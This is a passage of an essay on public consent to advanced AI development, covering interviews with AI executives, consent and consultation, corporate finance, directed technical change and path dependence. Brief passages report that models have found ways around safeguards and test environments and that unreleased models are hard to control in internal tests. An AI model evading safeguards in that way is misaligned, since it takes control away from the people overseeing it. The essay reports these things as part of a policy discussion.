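# Public consent to the development of advanced AI, and whether its path is already fixed

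## What it would mean to ask the public about the development of AI

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the strongest present models, including systems more capable than people. A few companies build it with investors' money and the explicit or tacit permission of governments. The question of whether the rest of the public has agreed to this, or needs to, came up in November 2025, when Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for CBS's *60 Minutes*. Cooper remarked that nobody had voted on a change of this size. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Cooper then asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" (Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.)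 Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

Amodei proposed regulation, not a public vote. At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies were largely policing themselves. Some people distrusted his proposal. When Anthropic warned about an AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the people behind such warnings of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

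The clip spread again in November 2026. Some of the people who shared it called for a vote, and others replied that new technology has never needed one. Bolt (2026) took the second view in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall, and conceded that no one had elected Amodei but said this was OK. A year earlier, a reader had made the same point on the technology site Slashdot, commenting "It's called Capitalism" under *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI*.

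The news site Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand part of its decision-making to AI. Amodei called it absurd to attribute that view to him and wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The journalist Garrison Lovely replied within a day. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all. Lovely asked whether any public would approve building it in a referendum or in a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence and makes recommendations.

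One objection to asking the public about AI is that technology has never needed a vote. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist who supports a vote, describes the usual arrangement in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*: companies build products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally step in against poisons, child labour or unsafe workplaces. This description is mostly accurate, but the arrangement works best when the people a product harms are also the ones who can decline to buy it. Someone who loses a job to an AI system gains nothing by refusing to subscribe to it. (Whether people who use AI have thereby consented to it is a separate question.) Sidley worries instead that hardly anyone can trace a shift in what millions of people believe back to the model that caused it, whereas inspectors can measure a poison.

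In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was working out how "wide swaths of the world" could vote for the members of a governance board. He said that if he were outside the project, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Both remarks appear in Tad Friend's profile "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" (title as given in Lashinsky (2016), *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). No such elections followed. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, then and now*, compared the quotation with the safety committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024 and asked what had happened to the wide swaths of the world. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* compares it with the present board, which consists of Altman, a retired US Army general, a computer scientist and several current or former executives.

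Altman later made a narrower proposal, which *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* recounts in The New Atlantis. Representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions would write a document setting out what AI systems should and should not do, and developers would follow it. Ordinary people would have elected members of the 2016 board, whereas this document would come from states. It would cover how the systems behave, and the proposal took for granted that they would be built.

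### What the systems can do, and what their builders want

By September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code and speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Businesses already use such models for customer service and medical research. Models have also begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments, and Castro cites an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether some internal models are safe to release. Developers want to build far more capable systems. Amodei hopes for AI that works alongside the best human scientists and makes a century of medical progress in five or ten years, and has also described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) says several companies are racing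 towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The step after that is superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Teslo also cites an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who predicted that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and live on government welfare. Lin added, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI."

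### The choices inside a development path

The development path of AI is the set of choices about which AI to build, how fast, by whom, for what uses and within what limits. "Do you want AI?" would make a poor ballot question because it combines these choices, and a sensible person might give a different answer to each.

One question for the public is which capabilities developers should pursue. A system that designs cancer drugs and a system that designs its own successor are different goals, even if both grow out of the same general model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 about only one capability, superintelligence. They asked for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and "strong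 public buy-in". Someone could sign that and still want every medical use of AI now on offer. The quoted wording leaves open how anyone would establish public buy-in.

The speed of AI development is also a choice, or at least the people in charge now talk as if it is. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) recounts that on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models, Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk answered "Dario is right". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. A person who wants advanced AI may still want another ten years before it is built, to retrain or to see whether the safety research works.

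Ownership gets less attention. Companies now build most of the leading models, and Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). A listing lets members of the public buy a stake, but shareholders generally vote in proportion to their holdings rather than having one vote each. Governments could own the systems instead, or supervise the owners. When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he first answered "to the right combination of governments", then shifted to "some kind of joint governance" when pressed on handing over the company.

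Most present rules concern uses and limits. Amodei rejects letting AI govern a society but mostly favours letting it finish a task alone, such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software. However, he thinks deployment may have to slow or stop where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. At present, each company largely judges for itself when it has reached either limit.

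In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) divide the process more finely, with stages that include collecting and labelling data, designing the model and setting its training goals. They hold that everyone affected has a legitimate interest at each stage, while a small number of decision-makers now settle most of it. Their list opens with authorisation, meaning whether anyone should develop and deploy an AI system in a given setting. That step is easy to picture for a system that screens job applicants at a public agency. It is harder to locate for a general-purpose model, because a company trains the model first and customers find uses for it afterwards. By the time there is a particular use to authorise, the company has already decided to develop the model.

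### Consent, consultation and lawmaking

People who say that nobody asked them may be complaining of quite different omissions.

Individual consent is one person's informed and voluntary permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. Surgery is the standard example. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, and permission from the patient's neighbours wouldn't change that. If developing AI required this kind of consent from everyone it might affect, a single refusal would stop it. This is one reason to doubt that individual consent can be the right standard for a decision about a whole society.

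Collective consent is permission given by a group through a procedure, and it may bind members who said no. For example, if the flat owners in a building vote for a new roof, those who voted against it still get the roof and pay their share. The procedure and some protection for the losers make this tolerable, but people can dispute both in a way they can't dispute a signature on a hospital form. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, point out that people have broadly understood consent as an individual's act, and they try to derive society's consent from the attitudes of its members. In their model, each voter reports how much she values each option and which options she finds acceptable. Several options can pass, or none. A procedure for consent has to allow the group to refuse every option, whereas an election has to produce a winner, even for a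 voter who dislikes all the candidates.

Consultation is asking people for their views without being bound by the answer. A town council that invites comments on a new bus route, reads them and then keeps its original plan has still consulted the residents. Most of what AI companies have done so far to involve the public is consultation. For example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Lovely dismisses such exercises as dressed-up "market research", since the company decides whether and how to use the answers. That seems too harsh, because a company can learn something from 1,000 people and act on it. But Lovely is right about who decides, since the participants had no power to compel any change. They were also consulted only on how Claude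 should behave, when its existence was already settled.

Most binding public decisions come from ordinary lawmaking. Elected representatives set a speed limit, for example, and drivers must obey it even if nobody asked them about that road. Voters can remove the representatives later. Lawmaking is related to collective consent because an election authorises a legislature to act for everybody. But that authorisation is general, and a voter who cares about AI may have had to choose between two candidates who never mentioned it. A referendum instead puts one matter to the voters directly.

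Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lovely stems from these differences. When Amodei speaks of democratic processes, he mainly means regulation and some joint oversight by elected governments, which he expects to take years. In February 2026 he raised the idea that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this yet because legislatures are so slow. Lovely wants a decision that binds the companies and includes the option of not building advanced AI.

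### Has the public chosen, could it choose, and should anyone ask it?

Whether the public has already chosen is a question of fact, but the answer depends on what counts as choosing. As Sidley notes, nobody held a referendum before companies released AI systems to billions of people. But all 50 American states introduced AI legislation in 2025, and 38 adopted or enacted measures, including rules on transparency and safety, as Rogelberg reports. Legislators have therefore set some limits, but they have mostly let companies decide whether to build more capable systems, and how quickly. A defender of present arrangements can call that a choice, since voters could have elected people who would act otherwise. A critic will answer that legislators who never took up a question have not decided it on the public's behalf.

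A referendum on AI development would have little effect if rival companies and countries would produce the same systems on much the same schedule whatever any electorate decided. American companies and officials often argue against binding rules on the ground that if the United States slows down, China wins. Landemore and Tang accept that no company can stop alone, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can stop. They think that companies and governments that could verify one another's restraint would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, so they may be able to slow down together even if none could do so alone. The public may also have more choice over some parts of AI development than others. A country might be unable to prevent a capability from appearing somewhere in the world but still be able to decide who owns the systems within its borders, or whether its schools and courts use them.

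Asking people for consent is meaningless when there is no alternative. A doctor does not ask patients to consent to growing older. It might still be useful for an official to ask people how they want to prepare for something inevitable, but their answers would not be permission for it. However, earlier decisions can eliminate alternatives, and people who were not consulted while those alternatives existed still have a reasonable complaint, even though a vote would no longer help them.

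Even where alternatives exist, it does not follow that the public should choose among them. Societies leave many real choices to owners, judges, scientists or doctors, sometimes for good reasons. Anyone who wants the public to decide about AI has to explain why citizens should make this choice together. People most often point to the number affected and the size of the stakes. Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry whom Sidley quotes, complains that six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent", while privately accepting a 20% chance that everyone dies. The 20% is Harris's account of what the heads of the leading laboratories believe, but his complaint does not depend on the exact figure, because most people would expect some say even if the chance of death were much smaller.

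Sidley lists the objections in a single line (China, underinformed voters, the Constitution, private markets), but they differ in kind. People who raise China mainly doubt that the public's choice would have any effect, and evidence about rival states and verification bears on that. People who object that voters are underinformed accept that a choice exists but dispute who should make it. Better information, or a procedure that gives people time to learn before they decide, might answer their objection. Neither would persuade someone who thinks a company's products are its own business. Sidley still calls for a vote, but admits to having "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

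## How money, competition and early choices set the path of AI now

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI made 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI chooses which models count as notable, so the list doesn't include every model. These figures show who builds the models, but not whether the public has had a choice. Companies also make nearly all cars, but legislators decide what a car must have before anyone may drive it. Following a model from its funding to its release, and asking who decides at each step, can help show whether companies have set the path of AI by themselves.

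### From capital to release

Anthropic is convenient to follow because it had to tell investors how it works before it listed its shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as building a model that can do most of the work of developing the next one.

Anthropic raised about $117 billion after fees from its share offering in November 2026 and a private sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of those seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay the rent, and has now bought about $1 billion of its stock. But these investors got no general vote, and neither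 did Amazon and Google for their larger stakes of 14.6% and 13.4%.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Everyone who buys ordinary shares splits the other 49.9%, so the founders can outvote them all. These votes elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

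Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, directors may, for example, weigh wider effects against profit when deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system. The company created the trust partly because it thought this latitude was not enough. But the people affected have no vote on how the board balances these interests.

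Executives have to secure computing power years before they know how much they will need. By November 10, Anthropic had purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Suppliers have some power at this stage because developers depend on what a few firms can deliver. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Suppliers' contracts also set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, although Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that suppliers use them as pressure.

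Executives and senior researchers then choose what to work on. At Anthropic they have chosen to automate AI research, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company selling shares has legal reasons to emphasize such threats, so the claim is weak evidence that Anthropic had no alternative, though it is better evidence of what its leaders believe.

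The same people decide whether to start training and how long to delay it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to train new models at all, because the strongest existing ones are so hard to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of learning from data, for a recent model to improve security.

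A company can use a finished model internally before selling it. Mills's sources say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

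When a company uses a model internally to speed up its own research, the public can't refuse it in the usual way, by not buying it, and may not know it exists. Some people would reserve future frontier models for internal use. That might spare the public some of the dangers of release, but only the companies would then have the most capable systems. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

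Executives also decide whether to release a model and on what terms. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it harder for outside researchers to check claims about safety. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits first when deciding on releases, while OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

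Only the company, its investors and its suppliers take part in this sequence until there is something to buy. Governments could intervene at any point, but American legislators have mostly left these decisions to the companies.

### How profits steer invention

Technology can develop in a particular direction without anyone planning it. Directed technical change is the economic theory that the direction of invention responds to profits, prices and policy. The idea goes back at least to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when labour or another input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The direction matters because similar knowledge can serve very different ends. Daron Acemoglu notes in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that early twentieth-century chemists made possible both synthetic fertiliser and the mass production of more powerful explosives.

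The more profitable of two inventions can be the less valuable to society. In an example with invented numbers, a firm has the staff to build only one of two AI systems. The first would replace call-centre workers. It would earn the firm 12 and be worth 8 to society, counting the workers' losses as well as everyone's gains. The second would help the same workers deal with harder calls. It would earn the firm 10 and be worth 14 to society. The firm builds the first because it earns more, and society gets 6 less than it could have.

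Now the government offers a subsidy of 3 for the system that assists workers. The firm would earn 13 from it instead of 10, so it switches to that system. Apart from the cost of raising the tax, the subsidy only transfers money from taxpayers to the firm. A tax of 3 on the other system would lead to the same choice, since the firm would earn 9 from it, which is less than 10. Officials don't have to design software for this to work, but they have to know which system is better for society, because if they get that wrong they pay the firm to build the worse one.

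A firm can earn more from a technology that is worth less to society. One reason is that a wage can overstate what society gives up by employing someone. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could produce only $20 worth an hour in her next-best job, and an AI system can do her present work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

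Markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, can also distort the choice. Acemoglu suspects this happens in medicine, where treatments for late-stage disease seem to have higher markups than prevention. One melanoma drug he mentions sold for $120,000 a course and extended life by about four months. Prestige may also distort the direction of research. Many AI researchers admire systems that match human performance, and Acemoglu thinks this draws talent towards automation and away from tools that make people better at their jobs.

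His model has two technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who work on whichever pays them more. Let technology 2 be automation and technology 1 be tools that assist workers, and compare how advanced the two are by dividing the level of the second by the level of the first. If both have the same markup, the best ratio for society differs from the market's ratio as follows:

best ratio ÷ market ratio = [(1 − τ₂) ÷ (1 − τ₁)]^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

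Here τ is the harm that a technology does to bystanders, σ (sigma) is roughly how easily the economy can substitute one technology for the other, and δ (delta) is how much past progress in a field helps further progress in the same field. In an example where automation has a τ of 0.1, assistance has a τ of 0, and σ is 1.5, the best ratio is about 85% of the market's if past progress gives no advantage (δ = 0), but only about 53% if δ is 0.5. The harm is the same in both cases, but with the higher δ each advance in automation makes the next one easier. This makes the market's choice respond more strongly to profits and society's best choice respond more strongly to harm. When δ is greater than 1 ÷ σ, research almost always ends up in only one technology.

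Acemoglu estimated the main quantities from studies of industrial automation, medical research and car engines, and found sizeable distortions in all three. He calls the evidence suggestive, and none of it is about current AI models.

### The case for building a different kind of AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson apply this reasoning to AI. They want more "pro-worker" AI, meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do. They imagine an airline choosing between two tools for its mechanics. One gives directions detailed enough for an untrained person to inspect a plane. The other advises a trained mechanic on tests and repairs, and lets her practise on realistic cases. Either tool gets the planes maintained, but only the second gives the airline a reason to value the mechanic's training.

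A real case comes from China, where food couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got worse reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform added a voice chatbot that turned speech into text and text into speech. The chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews, and the hearing-impaired couriers went on to outperform the others.

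Acemoglu and colleagues think that the market undersupplies such tools, even though useful tools should be profitable. One reason they give is that some managers would rather depend less on their staff, especially where relations with a union are bad. Another is that leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and start-ups that build on those companies' platforms face similar incentives. They also blame a widespread belief that the field's highest aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities. However, they admit that their evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist of how AI effort divides between replacing and assisting workers.

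The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects that he cannot tell from the paper by Acemoglu and his co-authors what pro-worker AI is. One of their examples supports his objection. The US patent office introduced an AI search tool that finds documents similar to those an examiner has marked as relevant. Acemoglu and his co-authors tentatively call it pro-worker, but say it may just save labour if it only gets the same work done faster. A government that wanted to subsidise pro-worker tools would therefore have to know how each office would use the software, and a developer may not know this either.

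*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions, not from a plan made in Washington. This is a good objection to a detailed plan but a weaker one to a tax or subsidy, which changes what those businesses find profitable. Acemoglu himself thinks markets are better than governments at trying out new methods, and accepts that governments have often failed at picking winners.

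Events have weakened another part of the case. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argued in February 2026 that AI would often be better at assisting people than at replacing them, because an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes while an automatic system has to be nearly flawless. They also doubted that AGI was close. Since then, Claude has come to write over 90% of Anthropic's code, and an unreleased model has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Developers can no longer assume that AI will be too unreliable to replace people, at least in software and mathematics. But the argument that what is profitable for a firm can differ from what is valuable to society does not depend on AI being unreliable, and it matters more if AI can replace more people.

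Acemoglu argues from history that similar technology has had different results in different places. In a lecture that Le Grand Continent published as *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), he recalls that Henry Ford's factories automated many tasks while creating new jobs in repair, engineering and clerical work. Ford did this for profit, and strong unions later won workers a share of the gains. Acemoglu also notes that wage inequality fell in Sweden during part of the period when it rose in the United States, although both countries had access to the same technology. The comparison is good evidence that institutions affect who gains from an invention, but weaker evidence on whether Sweden could have changed what the rest of the world invented.

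### How an early lead can settle later choices

Path dependence means that early choices tend to make alternatives harder to adopt later, so the outcome depends on the order of events. The economist Brian Arthur gave a simple model of it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B.

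Say that each adopter values her favourite at 10 and its rival at 8, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the same technology, because more users mean more advice, repairs and accessories. At first, people take their favourites. Then, by chance, A gets ahead by five adopters to two. The next person prefers B, which would give her 10 + 2 = 12. But A would give her 8 + 5 = 13, so she takes A. The lead is now four, and it can only grow, because from here on even people who prefer B choose A. (With a lead of two she would have been indifferent. Assume that people then stick with their favourite.)

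With these numbers, one technology gets three adopters ahead after an average of nine adoptions. Nobody has chosen the outcome, even though each person chose freely. Whoever happened to arrive early can decide it for the whole market, and the thousandth adopter's preference makes no difference.

In this version nobody has much to regret, because A and B are equally good. But if B gains 2 for each earlier adopter instead of 1, B is much better for a large group. A could still win, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the first three people all prefer it. The fourth person then gets at least 11 from A and at most 10 from B, so that person and everyone after choose A. After a hundred adopters, A is worth at most 110 to the next person. B would have been worth at least 208 if the same hundred had chosen it.

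The economic historian Paul David gave a real example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s, when its designers were trying to stop typewriters' typebars from jamming. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought machines that typists could already use, so the layout survived long after the typebars had gone. August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that it was fast enough to repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

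Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that the rival keyboard was better. The Navy's comparison was badly designed, and Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. A later US government study, from 1956, found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that the owner of a better technology has good reason to overcome a competitor's early lead. In the example above, the maker of B could pay the fourth adopter 6 to choose it, pay the next two smaller sums if necessary, then recover the money from later customers.

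The reply greatly weakens the keyboard case. It weakens Arthur's model less, because the reply depends on somebody owning the better technology and being able to collect the gains. That may be true of a faster keyboard or a cheaper chip, but it is doubtful for a slower and safer way of developing AI, since most of the benefit would go to people who never buy anything from the company that adopts it.

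### What looks locked in

Contracts for computing power are among the hardest things to reverse. Anthropic had disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments by early November, of which $213.8 billion carried conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company has less room to escape the rest. Its later filing projects $451.6 billion of obligations before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Mowshowitz reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the share sale, so it could pay for some time without growing. But it eventually has to sell far more AI than it does now, which makes a long pause expensive.

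However, these contracts commit Anthropic to paying for computing power, not to a particular use of it. The same data centre could run tools for nurses or a system that designs its own successor. The supply of chips is less flexible, because almost every leading design depends on TSMC's factories. A company that wanted to build AI on very different hardware would struggle to find a manufacturer. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, which spreads the factories over more places, but the same company still controls them.

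Who leads AI development looks much less settled. According to Quartz, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor as of March 2026, and the lead had changed hands several times in about a year. Developers can also improve models without making them larger. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B got results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its developers had chosen and cleaned their data carefully.

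Research aims and business models fall somewhere in between. No contract forces researchers to pursue AGI, but many of those who could choose another aim joined their companies to pursue AGI. An outsider who wanted a different kind of AI would have to change what these researchers find worthwhile as well as what their employers find profitable.

### Whether investors set the agenda

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue that no corporate structure can make a private company pursue AGI on the public's behalf. (The cover is dated March 2023, but the essay discusses later events.) Developing AGI involves many decisions, such as how to find and filter training data, where the public interest and investors' returns will predictably conflict. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal write, "those billions will ultimately set the agenda, irrespective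 of corporate structure".

Lazar and Pascal cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as evidence. The company's nonprofit board, which had no duty to maximise profits, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft (OpenAI's largest investor) offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not then keep the company together. This supports Lazar and Pascal's doubts about legal structure, though the staff's threat probably mattered at least as much as the investors' money.

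Anthropic is a harder case for the view that investors set the agenda, since Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of it but have no general vote. If investors do set it, the obvious way is through the company's need for money. The founders can refuse what a particular investor wants, but they can't build at this scale without investors, and investors want revenue. Another explanation is that the founders and researchers wanted to build very capable AI from the start and looked for investors who would pay for it. In that case, money has determined the speed and scale of the work more than its aim. The public has no part in the decision under either explanation.

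Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that accepts inputs has already decided which questions are open. Anthropic's consultation on Claude's constitution, for example, took input only on how the model should behave. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether it wants AGI at all. If it does, they recommend a "public option", a well-funded developer that would work alongside the private ones but purely in the public interest. This would give the public some control over one developer. But unless the public's decision on AGI bound all developers, the public option would add another organisation trying to build it.

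### Where the public already has influence

Public money has helped set the path of AI alongside company money. Until very recently, the US federal government paid for about a fifth of all American research and development, and Acemoglu and colleagues credit this funding with shaping both academic and private research since the Second World War. Private investment now dominates AI. Quartz puts it at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000, so the government has clearly influenced the path there. This doesn't show that the Chinese public has influenced it, since the public can't vote that government out.

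Elected governments have also helped the industry. The US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona under a law that Congress passed in 2022, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson list the tax code among the things that skew firms' investment decisions. Voters could remove the politicians who made these choices, which is evidence against the idea that AI has developed outside democratic politics. However, supporting an industry is a much vaguer decision than approving a system that could replace most workers.

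Public buyers may have even more influence. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Congress used this power in 2009, when it created payments and penalties to make hospitals adopt electronic health records. Less than a decade later, nearly all hospitals had them, up from about 10%. A government that paid for AI to help nurses and teachers could create a large market for it, but would have less influence over a company that values its AI mainly for use in its own research.

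Private customers also affect the path, because companies need their business. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to a strong new competitor from OpenAI. A developer that loses customers has to respond, but customers' influence depends on how much they spend. A developer may listen to a business that buys thousands of subscriptions when deciding what to build next. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, makes a related complaint that people can freely choose among the options on a screen but have little influence over which options appear. She proposes that before a school board or public agency signs an AI contract, it should publish the terms in plain language, give the people affected time to question them, and explain which of their concerns changed the agreement.

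## The argument that advanced AI cannot be avoided

Voters, customers and public buyers can influence AI only if the course of its development can still be changed, and many people think it can't. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, who told US senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He argued that anyone can read the published algorithms and send AI software around the world at the press of a button.

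A good argument that advanced AI is unavoidable needs only four premises. Many people know how to build AI or could work it out. Many companies and countries have the means to do so. Whoever has advanced AI gains a large advantage over whoever lacks it, so at least some of them will want to build it. And nobody can reliably hold all of them back. Therefore someone will build it, even if most people would rather nobody did. This argument doesn't depend on technological determinism, the view that human choice cannot much alter the course of technology. Hardly anyone accepts that view without qualification.

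The likelihood that someone builds a dangerous system depends heavily on how many developers could build it. If twenty developers each have a 10% chance of deciding to build it in a given decade, and they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refrain is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With three developers, it is about 73%. An agreement among the developers would also change the result, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

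### The premises in late 2026

The basic methods are public. Developers keep many of the newest refinements to themselves, but secrecy has not kept their competitors far behind.

It is much less clear that many developers can use these methods to build the most advanced systems. University departments and most governments could not afford computing on Anthropic's scale, and nearly all of them would have to get their chips from TSMC. However, the cost of matching an older system falls quickly as developers find more efficient methods, and many organisations can probably build a new capability some years after the few that are able to build it first.

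Advanced AI already gives a large advantage in software and mathematics, but its advantage in war is harder to judge. Steam engines and electricity strengthened armies slowly, mainly by making whole economies more productive, so a country that adopted them a little late could often catch up. AI may be different if it speeds up AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead. But a country gains this advantage only if it can control the system, and the strongest unreleased models are already hard to control.

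No institution today has the power to stop everyone from developing advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this lack of control the "semi-anarchic default condition". *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers the possibility that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people had left that condition. Reliable protection would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist now, which many people would find frightening in themselves. One of Bostrom's examples is home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. By contrast, the most advanced AI needs huge data centres and chips from a few suppliers, so governments have far fewer places to watch. Treaty proposals commonly rely on this, but it would help less as better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips.

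The argument's premises are more plausible over fifty years than over five. Today, a few companies and governments could probably delay the most advanced systems if they acted together, but it is hard to see how they could guarantee that nobody would ever build them.

### Why inventions seem to arrive in order

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a more general reason to expect this in *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967). Karl Marx had written that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner thought that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and that societies which develop technology have to pass through roughly the same stages, such as electricity before nuclear power.

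Part of Heilbroner's evidence was simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Without Bell, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time. Heilbroner took such cases to mean that inventors work along a common frontier of knowledge. He also noted that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700) and that scientists can often predict its general direction decades in advance.

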